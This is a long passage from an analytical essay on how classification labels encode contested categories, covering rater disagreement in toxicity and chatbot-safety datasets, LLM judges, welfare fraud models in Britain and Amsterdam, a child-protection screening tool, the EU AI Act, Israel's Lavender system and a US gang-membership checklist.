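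Gordon and colleagues then asked moderators from sites such as Discord and Reddit to design juries for an imaginary platform. The 16 juries they analysed had almost three times the share of non-white members in the original dataset. The juries' decisions differed from the standard classifier's on about 14% of comments. Raters disagreed 46% of the time on those comments, compared with 37% on the rest.

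This doesn't show that the new decisions were better, and some of the 14% may be due to the new model rather than the juries. The researchers changed both at once, and their model was more accurate than the standard one even at predicting the average of the original raters. A fairer comparison would run the same model with the original mix of raters and then with the moderators' juries.

### What counts as an unsafe reply

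Developers of chatbots also need labels for whether a reply is safe. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected such labels in *DICES Dataset* for conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. In the smaller of two sets, 123 Americans rated the last reply in each of 350 conversations. In the larger, 173 people in India and the United States each rated some of 990 conversations, and each conversation received 60 to 70 ratings, compared with three to five in most projects.

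Raters of the smaller set answered 16 safety questions in five categories:

- harmful content, which could directly lead to serious and immediate harm to people or animals;
- unfair bias, which incites hatred against a person or group;
- misinformation, meaning theories that are demonstrably false or out of date;
- political affiliation, which includes engaging in a controversial topic or playing it down;
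- policy violations, such as promoting a brand or a celebrity.

If a rater answered yes to any question, the researchers counted that rater as judging the reply unsafe. A rater who objects to a reply promoting a brand of trainers therefore gives the same overall label as one who thinks the reply could get someone killed. By this rule, 33% of the ratings were "unsafe", just over 60% were "safe" and the rest were "unsure".

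The dataset keeps the separate answers, but people who reuse it may rely on the overall one. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark that tests whether language models can simulate human answers, draws on the larger set. Its sample question asks whether a chatbot's reply seems unsafe for any reason. The user has said they are fine, and the chatbot answers that they don't have to talk if they don't want to. A "yes" might mean that the reply is cold or that the chatbot has missed a person in distress, and the label would not show which.

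The smaller set also has labels from trust-and-safety experts, who disagreed with the majority of ordinary raters on 34% of conversations. In 30% of conversations the expert said unsafe and the majority said safe, and in 4% the reverse happened. The set deliberately includes many difficult conversations, so disagreement would probably be less common in everyday use. The imbalance still suggests that the experts applied a stricter standard.

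The experts also define the guidelines for raters, so they may have been enforcing company policies that the public doesn't care about. Or they may have recognised dangers that the public missed. A developer should respond differently in the two cases. If a reply recommends a fatal dose of a drug and most raters don't know the dose is fatal, their votes are not a reason to call the reply safe.

Developers train chatbots on preference data, which usually come from raters who compare two replies and say which is better. The criterion may be as vague as "helpfulness". Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues note in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) that raters can reasonably disagree about how length affects helpfulness. Someone who wants a quick answer and someone who wants a thorough one will choose different replies, and the data will contain one vote for each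 with no explanation.

### When a language model is the judge

Developers often use language models to rate chatbot replies, because human raters are slow and expensive, and check such a "judge" by comparing its ratings with human ones. Guerdan, Barocas and their co-authors found that this check can be misleading when a rater has to choose one answer but thinks two are reasonable, a situation they call rating indeterminacy.

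Suppose 100 people consider whether a reply is toxic. Thirty think that only "toxic" is a reasonable answer, 30 think that only "not toxic" is, and 40 think either would do. If those 40 have to choose and 10 of them pick "toxic", 40% of all the answers will be "toxic". Suppose a language model rates the same answers as reasonable equally often, but outputs "toxic" three-quarters of the time when either would do. It will output "toxic" 60% of the time. If a reply is blocked when more than half of the answers are "toxic", the humans' answers would allow this one and the model's would block it, even though their ratings of which answers are reasonable match.

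Guerdan and colleagues describe the general case with the formula

O = F(Eθ)

where θ gives the share of people who, after careful thought, would accept each set of answers. E describes their slips, F describes how they choose when several answers seem reasonable, and O is the distribution of answers in the dataset. Analysts see only O, and many different values of θ can produce it. The 40% above would also result if 40 people were sure the reply was toxic and 60 were sure it wasn't. The researchers' remedy is to let raters mark every answer they find reasonable, or to add an option such as "maybe" for people who think either answer would do.

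In their simulations, a decision based on one rater per item differed from the decision of the whole population 30% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because the simulations made every mix of opinions equally likely and most real comments are less divisive. Using three raters per item instead of one improved the choice of judge more than any other change they tried.

The final version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 real rating tasks and nine commercial language models. The usual check sometimes selected a judge that performed up to 31% worse than the one selected with the new method. That is the worst case, but the new method takes little enough effort to be worth using anyway. Models seem to have biases of the kind the theory describes. CIP's blog post *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* warns that a model asked to choose the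 better of two equally good options will favour one of them.

### Separating a different reading from a mistake

Perspectivists need a way to tell a sincere difference from a slip. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a statistical framework for this. They treat the label that rater i gives to item j on occasion t as the result of five things:

label ~ f(μⱼ + δᵢⱼ, βⱼ, ρᵢ, σᵢⱼₜ)

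In the newspaper's case, μ is the meaning raters in general see in the remark about thefts, and δ is one rater's own stable reading of it, such as Uma's view that it accuses her family. β is the ambiguity of the remark, which may be hard for anyone to judge without seeing what it was replying to. ρ is a rater's general tendency, such as Ruth's strictness about everything, and σ is momentary noise from tiredness or distraction. Perspectivists have good reason to preserve δ, but hardly anyone would want to keep σ.

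The researchers tested the framework on a task in which raters decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Four raters labelled 500 pairs of sentences and explained their answers. Two months later, they reviewed all the labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them. If a rater rejected her own earlier label, it was probably a mistake, but if she still accepted it and the others didn't, she may well have read the sentences differently.

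On ambiguous items, the odds that a label would depart from the consensus were nine times as high as on other items. This difference is partly a product of the method, because the researchers identified ambiguous items from the raters' own answers. But raters were also less likely to reject their own labels on these items. Chew and colleagues conclude that stable differences between people explain the disagreement better than a single truth with some noise does.

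Their figures only partly support this. They used the reviews to estimate how much different factors contributed to whether one rater accepted another's label. The variance was 0.94 for differences between items, 1.16 for the reviewer's general strictness, and only 0.23 for the tendency of particular pairs of raters to agree or disagree. The researchers consider this last factor the hallmark of different readings. A stricter reviewer may understand the task the same way as the others but be harder to please. Four raters are also too few to show much about people in general, and Chew and colleagues acknowledge that two raters can agree because they share a bad habit.

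This test would be more useful on toxicity labels, where the case for several correct answers is stronger. Few datasets include the repeat ratings the test requires.

### Careless answers and chosen jurors

Keeping every answer means keeping careless ones too. If Sol said no to the remark about thefts only because he skimmed it, correcting his vote would make the remark a positive example by majority vote. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 raters from their smaller set, for reasons such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Such signs are a better test of carelessness than disagreement with the majority, which would remove the people perspectivists want to include. But they don't catch a careful rater who misunderstands a dialect, and the researchers say that separating sincere disagreement from noise needs more work. Asking raters to review their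 own labels later would help, though it means paying them twice.

A more serious difficulty is that someone has to choose whose votes count. The editor gave people from abroad two of the three jury seats, but another editor might have given them one. Gordon and colleagues accept that a site could choose jurors badly or in bad faith, and say that a classifier based on racist jurors would be racist. They reply that majority vote also has a jury, which nobody chose deliberately and which was 74% white in their dataset. They want sites to publish the make-up of their juries and let people try alternatives and challenge the choice.

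That is a convincing reply to anyone who thinks majority vote is neutral. But a site could still try ten juries and publish the one that gives the answers it wanted, so it should also choose the jury before seeing any decisions. Gordon and colleagues also warn that a platform might use a jury to avoid blame for what it removes, and they say the organisation that deploys the classifier should remain accountable.

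It is also unclear which characteristics a jury should represent. Race and gender are easy to record, but the studies by Sap and Gordon suggest that they explain only a modest part of how people rate comments. Choosing jurors by their attitudes might work better, and Sap and colleagues note that some developers of hate-speech datasets have recruited raters for their liberal views. A site that did this openly would have to say which views disqualify a juror, and collecting more votes would not settle that choice. If it excluded no one, it would be treating the answer of someone who denies that racism exists as one more perspective on whether a post is racist.

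### Decisions that have to be yes or no

The newspaper must either show or hide each comment, even when raters disagree. Perspectivists can reply that it should keep the full range of ratings until it has to decide, and then set the cutoff based on which mistakes would be worse. Guerdan and colleagues call the cutoff a policy decision. A support forum for immigrants might hide anything that at least 40% of raters find toxic, while the newspaper's politics page might hide only what at least 80% find toxic. Either could send close cases to a moderator. Gordon and colleagues' system can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a decision, which gives the moderator some idea of how close the case is.

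This works fairly well for comments, because a moderator can restore one that was hidden by mistake. It is harder to apply to people. If 40% of raters would call a man a gang member, the police still have to either list him or leave him off. They could require nearly all raters to agree before adding anyone, and record the dissenting votes so that a listed person's lawyer could ask about them. As long as the raters weren't all police officers, that would protect some people whom a bare majority would have listed.

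## The view that some categories should not be predicted at all

The police could decide who is a gang member without a model. Some critics think many categories should be decided this way, because no available label is close enough to what officials want to know, and a mistake can lead to someone losing their income, their children or their liberty. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) makes the fullest case for this view.

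The researchers use "predictive optimization" to mean using machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then deciding how to treat that person based on the prediction. One example is a college that admits applicants by their predicted first-year grades. The term doesn't cover a college that admits everyone above a certain test score, or one whose model imitates its past admissions officers. The researchers collected 47 likely examples from 387 reports, articles and web pages and chose eight to study closely, including COMPAS and the tool that used health costs as a proxy for health needs.

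### Seven objections

One of their seven objections concerns specification error, in that the label, which they call the target, never quite matches the construct. Three more partly overlap with this one. People can improve the target without improving the construct, as when a borrower opens a shop credit card to raise her credit score. A decision based on a prediction can change the outcome, since higher bail may make reoffending more likely. And the training data often cover only people whom someone has already hired or lent to. The remaining objections are that social outcomes are hard to predict, that errors fall unevenly on different groups, and that a proper appeals process would use up much of the money that automation saves.

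Wang and colleagues give several reasons why engineers cannot remove the mismatch. Some constructs, such as crime, are not directly observable. The developer's goal may differ from the public's, as when police want more speeding tickets and the public wants safer roads. The goal may also be too vague to define or have too many parts for one variable to capture. Better record-keeping might help with the first problem but would do little for the others. Wang and colleagues add that social scientists often use imperfect proxies, but mostly to describe groups, whereas here each error affects a particular person.

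One example is a hypothetical state that replaces its minimum driving age with a prediction of each applicant's chance of an accident. Accidents are rare, so the developers train the model on speeding violations instead, much as lenders use late payments rather than write-offs.

Some mismatch always remains, but it may be large or small. Wang and colleagues found concrete evidence of a mismatch in three of their eight cases and partial or circumstantial evidence in the other five. One of the five is a life insurance tool that predicts deaths and lapsed policies, and a death is a nearly ideal label for an insurer. In the health case, a different label removed most of the racial gap. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) describes partial remedies for decisions that affect outcomes. If developers have recorded everything that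 influenced both the decision and the outcome, they can predict what would happen under a different decision. Otherwise, they can sometimes still put limits on the answer.

Wang and colleagues call predictive optimization "presumptively illegitimate", meaning that whoever wants to use such a system should first have to show that it is as accurate, fair and efficient as its sellers claim. Because this conclusion is about the burden of proof, they don't need to show that the mismatch is always large. At present, they say, campaigners have to prove harm one system at a time. They would ask much less of a travel agency that predicts who is about to book a holiday, and more of a government than of a company. They would also ask more when the decision is severe, imposes a burden or leaves the person without an alternative.

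### Fraud, error and refusal

Fraud requires intent, which a benefits record seldom shows. Suppose one man invents a tenancy to get more money, and another forgets to report that his rent has gone down. Both claims are inaccurate, and a model trained to flag inaccurate claims will treat the two men alike.

The models that governments use to look for welfare fraud mostly fall outside Wang and colleagues' definition, because they estimate whether an application is wrong now and learn from officials' decisions on earlier ones. Wang and colleagues call this "automating judgment" and think it inherits the faults of human judgement, apart from inconsistency. So we can use these models to test the objection about labels, but not the whole argument.

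Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to score requests for advances, which are loans for people waiting for their first payment of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. Staff review the requests that the model scores as high-risk. According to a DWP data protection assessment, officials trained an earlier version on claims that a fraud investigator had labelled as advances fraud or not. This label is fairly narrow, and an investigator could at least consider the claimant's intent.

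Elsewhere the department has used broader definitions of fraud. Its fairness assessment, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), counts a referral as correct if an employee then refused to pay, and describes the same cases as "confirmed to be fraudulent". Currie and Spring's *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK* (2025) analyses 51 freedom of information requests about the department's automated checks. In one reply, officials said that the model flags claims as having a potentially high risk of "incorrectness", not for fraud investigation. The later public record of the tool, also titled *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describes the model's output as the probability that an advance is fraudulent, and the label only as "historic Advances outcome data". If those outcomes are refusals, someone who couldn't produce the right document in time may be a positive example of fraud.

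Refusals may also shape later versions of the model, because the outcome of each review goes back into the algorithm, according to The Guardian's *How the DWP is using AI to check benefit claims for fraud* (2023). If reviewers are too suspicious of one kind of claimant, the model could learn to refer more claimants of that kind. The department tries to prevent this by not telling reviewers the risk score or that a model made the referral, and by also sending them a random sample of requests that the model scored as low-risk.

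The department says the model is about three times as effective at identifying fraud as a random control sample. By the department's definition, this means staff refuse flagged requests about three times as often as requests in the random sample. The table compares some groups of claimants in the year to March 2025. A 2 in the first column would mean the model flagged people in that group twice as often as people in the comparison group.

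| Group | Compared with | Chance of being flagged | Chance that staff refuse a flagged request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |

The figures for people aged 55 to 65 are the most worrying, because the model flags them far more often and staff refuse them much less often once flagged. The department accepts that the model isn't working as well as it should for some age groups and plans to retrain it. The nationality figures are harder to interpret. Flagged foreigners and flagged Britons were refused equally often, which could mean that the model is finding more bad requests among foreigners, or that reviewers are stricter with them. After seeing confidential data, IMA (2026), a watchdog for the rights of European citizens in Britain, was satisfied that nationality is not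 a risk factor in the model. That rules out the most direct form of discrimination, but it doesn't help decide between the two explanations, because other facts about a claim may correlate with nationality.

A broad label is easier to defend if the only consequence is a check. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) wants to avoid paying the wrong people, whatever their motives, so "incorrect" is a better label for its purpose than "fraudulent". A refused claimant can ask again, and genuine claimants whom the model flags typically wait one day longer. But when officials report the results as fraud, they make the problem look more criminal than the evidence shows. The problem may also not be very large. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, reports that the model led staff to reject about 7,000 requests in three years and directly saved less than £5 million.

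### Amsterdam's "investigation-worthy" applicants

Amsterdam's officials knew that the national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city began designing its own model, Smart Check, in 2019, and consulted outside experts and welfare recipients. The model was meant to replace the caseworker who decides which welfare applications go to investigators. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes. Smart Check used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and any earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age.

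Amsterdam trained its welfare fraud algorithm on 3,400 past investigations, using the label "investigation-worthy". Investigators could reject an application, recommend a smaller payment or ask the applicant to correct the paperwork, so an application could be worth investigating without being fraudulent. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* notes that the city admitted its labelling was open to subjective interpretation. More than half of the training cases had the label, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients.

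Lighthouse Reports obtained results for the first version of the model, which show how much the verdict on bias depends on the measure.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of flagged applicants wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of applicants not worth investigating who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

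The third row suggests a bias against Dutch applicants, and the other rows suggest a bias against foreigners. The city chose to equalise the second row, so that each group would bear the same burden of needless investigations. That choice is reasonable, but every row except the first treats the officials' judgement of who was worth investigating as the truth. The figures imply that officials had judged about 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants to be worth investigating. If officials were quicker to find fault with a foreigner's paperwork, their bias accounts for some of that gap, and none of these measures would reveal it.

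The city then adjusted the training data, giving less weight to applicants worth investigating who had non-Western nationalities and more to those who had Western ones. The gap in wrongful flags almost disappeared in testing. But in a live pilot in 2023, the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than foreigners, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations, though the city had wanted fewer, and it was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating. The city shelved it in November 2023.

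This failure is weaker evidence against the category than it may seem. Lighthouse Reports suspects that the city set the cut-off for flagging too low, partly because investigation-worthy cases were much more common in the training data than in real life. A low cut-off would explain the extra investigations, and the city could have raised it. The new bias against Dutch applicants is harder to explain.

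The city's Participation Council, which includes benefit recipients and their advocates, wrote in 2022 that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so scoring every applicant was disproportionate and the experiment should stop. A better model would not have resolved this objection. Its members had already persuaded the city to drop age and some other variables, but they opposed the project whatever variables it used.

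### Foster care as a label for maltreatment

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child protection hotline staff use the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which reports to investigate. The tool's training label is meant to represent child maltreatment, but according to the Wang and colleagues project page, it is placement in foster care or multiple referrals within two years. A referral is an accusation and a placement is an action by the authorities, so a child whose abuse nobody notices is a negative example. A child whose neighbour keeps calling the hotline may be a positive example even if the neighbour is wrong.

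The label can also depend on the score. If a high score leads to an investigation, and the investigator finds a reason to remove the child, the placement will look like a successful prediction. An equally troubled family with a low score may get no investigation and so no placement. The inputs are uneven too. Wang and colleagues point out that the tool uses records of public services, such as publicly funded therapy, but has no such records for families who pay through private insurance.

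The best-known criticism is about race. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared the tool's scores with hotline staff's decisions in its first years. If the county had followed the scores alone, the share of Black children investigated would have been 20 percentage points higher than the share of white children. Staff often overruled the tool, and the actual gap was 9 points. County officials told the Associated Press that the research was hypothetical, because the score is never the sole basis for a decision and staff can always override it. That is a fair description of how the tool works, but it means that the staff, not the tool, reduced the gap. After the criticism, Oregon dropped a similar tool.

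The tool's developers have a better answer on the label. *Hospital Injury Encounters of Children Identified by a Predictive Risk Model for Screening Child Maltreatment Referrals* (2020), by Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, used hospital records to show that children with high scores had been treated for injuries more often than children with low scores. A hospital visit isn't a decision by the child protection agency, so this is evidence of convergent validity, and few developers of such tools have tried anything similar. The evidence is weaker for neglect than for physical abuse, because neglect may never cause an injury. People also disagree much more about what counts as neglect. One person may report a nine-year-old who is home alone after school because his mother is at work, while another may think this is normal.

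### Where European law draws a line

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, prohibits some predictions outright. The prohibitions below have applied since February 2025.

- **Crime prediction.** Nobody may use AI to assess the risk that a person will commit a crime if the assessment is based solely on profiling or on personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a crime.
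- **Social scoring.** Nobody may use AI to rate people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context, or to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to what they did.
- **Biometric categorisation.** Nobody may use AI to sort individuals by biometric data, such as their faces, in order to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. There are exceptions for labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric data and for some police work.

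Only the rule on biometrics comes close to banning the prediction of certain categories, and it applies only to predictions made from biometric data. A company that guessed people's politics from their shopping would not break this rule, though it might break data protection law. None of the three rules depends on whether the label is valid or the category is disputed.

The rule on crime prediction may even give developers a reason to use a vague label. It could cover a model that predicts welfare fraud from a personal profile, since fraud is a crime, but it probably wouldn't cover the same model if the developers called the positive cases "incorrect", because an honest mistake is not a crime. The rule on social scoring probably wouldn't have stopped Smart Check either, since an applicant's assets and past benefits are clearly related to welfare. The Act regulates AI in public benefits mainly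 through its rules for "high-risk" systems, which it permits under conditions such as registration with the European Commission. It doesn't apply in Britain or the United States, but it does cover their companies when they supply or use AI in the EU.

### Officials already use these categories

An agency that gives up its model still has to decide which applications to check and which families to visit. The best argument against Wang and colleagues is that its officials will use the same disputed categories anyway, less consistently and with fewer records. In 1984, a Dutch welfare office cut off Albine Grumböck, a divorced mother of three, because it suspected that a male friend was contributing to her household. A neighbour who worked at the office had kept secret notes on his visits. She won in court, but the case concerned only one official's notes, and nobody could have tested how the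 office treated the next thousand claimants.

Having a model makes it possible to run that test. Amsterdam checked its caseworkers for bias only because it wanted something to compare Smart Check with. It found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and Dutch applicants than foreigners. Wang and colleagues accept much of this. They describe human judgement as noisy, costly and biased, and note that officials can use it without stating their goals.

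The human process isn't always worse, as the hotline staff in Allegheny showed. Consistency also does harm when the rule is wrong, because a bad model affects everyone it scores rather than just the people on one caseworker's list. In Michigan, a state system falsely accused 40,000 people of unemployment fraud.

People can inspect a written label only if they are allowed to see it. Amsterdam gave journalists several versions of its model and ran their tests on its own data. DWP fully answered only seven of the 51 requests that Currie and Spring studied, and sometimes gave one person a document it had refused to another. It also withholds the description of the training data from its public record of the advances model. The department argues that fraudsters could use such details. That is plausible for the list of warning signs but much less so for the definition of a positive example, since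 a fraudster gains little from learning whether officials count honest mistakes.

Wang and colleagues suggest alternatives to prediction, including simple published rules and partial lotteries among people who meet a minimum standard. For benefit checks, the nearest equivalent is to choose claims at random. Claims would then not be selected by an official's or a model's assessment of who looks dishonest, and no group would be checked more than its share of claims. On DWP's own figures, though, staff would have to check nearly three times as many people to refuse the same number of requests, and many of the extra people would be honest claimants waiting for money to pay the rent.

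## Do definitions drift towards association and contact?

Random checks suit welfare claims because a needless check usually does an honest claimant little harm. Armies can't choose targets at random, and immigration services can't choose whom to deport at random, so their officials have to decide who belongs to a hostile group. Much of their evidence is about association, meaning whom a person knows rather than what the person did. Critics fear that "member" then comes to mean "in contact with members".

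A detective who searches a gang leader's phone may treat the names in it as leads and end up clearing them all. If her department lists everyone in the phone as a gang member, contact is part of its operational definition of membership. That isn't drift if the department has always done it. Showing drift requires comparing the definition, or the people listed under it, at two or more dates, and agencies that keep such lists seldom publish the information needed to do this.

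### Lavender and the "Hamas operative"

The best-known allegation of drift concerns Lavender, a system that the Israeli army used in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Most public knowledge of it comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation based on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. Fortune (2024) noted that the magazine shared the accounts with the Guardian, but the Guardian doesn't provide independent confirmation because it relied on the same witnesses.

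According to the officers, Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Its developers trained it on data about known operatives of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, and it searched the rest of the population for people with similar characteristics. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, describes such a "target machine" without naming Lavender. The book lists characteristics that could raise a person's rating, including being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. The first is evidence of association. The other two may mean very little in a war, when people lose their phones or give them to relatives all the time, as one officer pointed out.

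The claim about labels comes from one source, who had worked with the data science team that trained Lavender. He said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, among them civil defence workers. Hamas governed Gaza, so it employed rescuers and police officers as well as fighters. A rescuer may call the same few colleagues at all hours and travel towards explosions. If he is a positive example, the algorithm will associate that pattern with militancy, and the source feared it would then flag other people with "a civilian communication profile". Officers said Lavender sometimes flagged police officers, civil defence workers, militants' relatives, and people who shared a militant's name or used his old phone.

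This would be a clear specification error, but the source gave no numbers. A dozen rescuers among several thousand fighters would hardly affect the model, while a few hundred might.

Most evidence of change over time comes from a senior officer whom the magazine calls B. Before the war, the army classed only senior commanders as "human targets", people it could bomb at home, and officers checked each case at length. After 7 October it extended that status to every member of Hamas's military wing. B. said that Lavender marked 37,000 people at its peak, but the number depended on "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is". At times officers defined "Hamas operative" more broadly, and the system began to bring up police and civil defence workers. On days without enough targets, they attacked at a lower threshold.

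B.'s account mixes a lower cut-off with a wider definition, but only the wider definition is drift. If officers accept a rating of 70 instead of 80, they accept more doubt about whether each man is a fighter, without changing what "fighter" means. Counting police officers as operatives changes the category, even though intelligence officers can be quite certain about every new name. B. does say that the definition changed, although a lower cut-off could also have brought in rescuers whose phone records looked like a fighter's.

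In the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, the legal scholar Emelie Andersin argues that widening the category undermines the principle of distinction, the rule that attackers must tell military targets from civilians. She says her main conclusions hold only if the reports are accurate, which seems right because there are so few witnesses.

### The 90% accuracy check

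The officers said that the army approved general use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, after intelligence staff had checked a random sample of several hundred marked people and found the system 90% accurate. If the sample had 300 people, chance would shift that figure by only about three percentage points either way. The choice of definition could shift it much more. The magazine first describes the check as one of "affiliation with Hamas", but later treats the remaining 10% as people outside the military wing. An invented breakdown of 100 marked people shows the difference.

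| Person marked | Number | Affiliated with Hamas | In the military wing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighter | 70 | yes | yes |
| Police officer or rescuer on the Hamas payroll | 20 | yes | no |
| No link to Hamas | 10 | no | no |

Precision, the share of marked people who really belong to the category, is 90% if the category is affiliation and 70% if it is membership of the military wing. Among 37,000 marked people, that means 3,700 wrong names in the first case and 11,100 in the second. The real split may have been very different, but the reported figure doesn't rule this one out. That figure also applies only to the cut-off in use when staff drew the sample, and a lower cut-off would probably have let in more mistakes.

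Later checks could have caught a drop in precision, but RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, found no sign of a process for correcting the model during operations. B. said that for junior targets he spent about 20 seconds making sure the person was a man. That check can't catch a male rescuer whom the system marked by mistake.

### The Israeli military's denial

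The Israeli military rejects this account. On a web page last updated on 19 October 2026, the IDF (2024) calls Lavender "a general-purpose database" that organises and cross-references existing intelligence. It says that the database is "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack", and that analysts cannot identify someone as a target solely because he appears in it. According to the IDF, an analyst must examine the case, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. The IDF calls the claim that such systems autonomously select targets "completely false".

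If officers followed these rules, a loose label would mostly have wasted analysts' time. The rules also allow the army to target only people who belong to an organised armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, or who take a direct part in hostilities, which excludes an ordinary civil defence worker. But the page doesn't explain who counts as an "operative" in the database, or whether Lavender rates people, so it leaves the allegation about the training data largely unanswered.

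The magazine also obtained a recording of a 2023 lecture by the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre. He described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to people on lists of known militants, and said his unit ranked the results and set a threshold. He didn't say it was Lavender, and he stressed that people make the final decisions. Still, the army evidently had a system that did more than organise records. The six witnesses and the military contradict each other on the separate question of whether officers skipped the required checks in the first weeks of the war.

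### The Alien Enemy Validation Guide

Officials can build association into a definition without any model. In March 2025 President Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime law of 1798, against the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua. The Department of Justice's *Guidance for Implementing the Alien Enemies Act* (2025) told officers to remove anyone aged 14 or over who was a Venezuelan citizen, was neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident of the United States, and was a member of the gang. Officers were to establish membership with a paper checklist, the "Alien Enemy Validation Guide". Sarabia Roman (2025), in *Declaration of Oscar Sarabia Roman*, gave a court a transcription of it on behalf of men whom the government had deported. The guide has 20 scoring items, including these:

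| Evidence | Points |
|---|---|
| Conviction under a law against gang-related activity | 10 |
| Telling an officer that one is a member or associate | 10 |
| Phone calls with known members about the gang's business | 10 |
| Taking part in crime with other members | 6 |
| Messages with known members | 6 |
| Court records that name the person as a member and describe specific gang activity | 5 |
| Tattoos that denote membership or loyalty | 4 |
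| Group photo with two or more known members | 2 |
| Living with known members | 2 |

An officer who counts 8 or more points is to "validate" the person as a member, subject to two comments on the form. With 6 or 7 points, the officer may do so after consulting a supervisor and the immigration service's lawyers. With 5 or fewer, the officer should not validate the person "at this time".

Suppose a Venezuelan called Luis plays football with two known gang members. He scores 6 points for texting one of them about training and 2 for standing beside both in the team photo, a total of 8. The texts need not concern the gang, because the item covers messages that discuss business with known members "and/or are communicating with" them. The item on phone calls does require gang business, so Luis would have scored nothing for calling his teammate about training instead.

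Under the first comment on the form, officers should consult a supervisor and the lawyers if all of a person's points come from the categories "symbolism" and "association". Someone with 4 points for a tattoo and 4 for clothing would get this consultation. Luis would not, because the guide puts messages under "documents and communications", even though all the evidence on him concerns whom he knows. The second comment requires at least one category to involve conduct or information from the past five years, and last week's texts would satisfy it.

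The weights are hard to defend as a measure of membership. Taking part in a crime with other members earns 6 points, and an indictment describing specific gang activity earns 5. Neither is enough alone, but a team photo and some texts together are. Officers may rarely have just one fact about someone who commits crimes with the gang, but that doesn't explain why texting a member should count for as much as joining him in a robbery.

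A score of 8 is not enough by itself to deport someone, because a supervisor must review and sign the officer's decision. The supervisor may consider all the relevant facts, ask for more information or require an interview, so a careful one might well spare Luis. The form also does not show how many people officers validated on evidence like his.

The guide provides no way to clear someone. According to a footnote, a score of 5 points or fewer "is not a finding that an alien is not an Alien Enemy", and officials may revisit the decision whenever they learn more. In Bekker and Davis's terms, a low scorer is unmarked rather than a confirmed negative.

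The same court filing contains a 2023 Border Patrol notice in which El Paso agents listed tattoos of trains, AK-47s and stars on the shoulders as possible signs of Tren de Aragua. They added that Chicago Bulls clothing, clocks and rose tattoos were typically related to Venezuelan culture and were not definite indicators. The agents had considered what else a sign might mean, which is a rough check of discriminant validity. The guide has no similar check for messages, although people text members for many reasons.

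None of this shows drift, because the guide treated contact as evidence of membership from its first version. An amended memo of 11 April 2025 kept the threshold of 8 points.

### The court cases

The March version of the memo denied people any judicial review after an officer validated them. The amended April version gives them a reasonable time to seek a writ of habeas corpus, which lets a judge examine whether a detention is lawful. Techdirt's *Supreme Court Pumps The Brakes* (2025) reported that the Supreme Court ruled against the administration on 16 May 2025, at an early stage of another case. The ruling followed an emergency order in April that had halted removals while officials were loading detainees onto buses.

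In September 2025 a panel of the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the president could not use the Alien Enemies Act against alleged members of the gang, with one judge dissenting, according to This Was News' *News on September 03, 2025* (2025). ABC News' *Appeals court dismisses case challenging Alien Enemies Act* (2026) reports that the full court took up the case but dismissed it on 13 August 2026 because the government had deported the three plaintiffs. Law360's *Full 5th Circ. Moots Challenge Of Trump's Use Of Enemies Act* reports that the government deported them without using the Act. The Fifth Circuit therefore left undecided whether the president could use the Act against the gang's alleged members.

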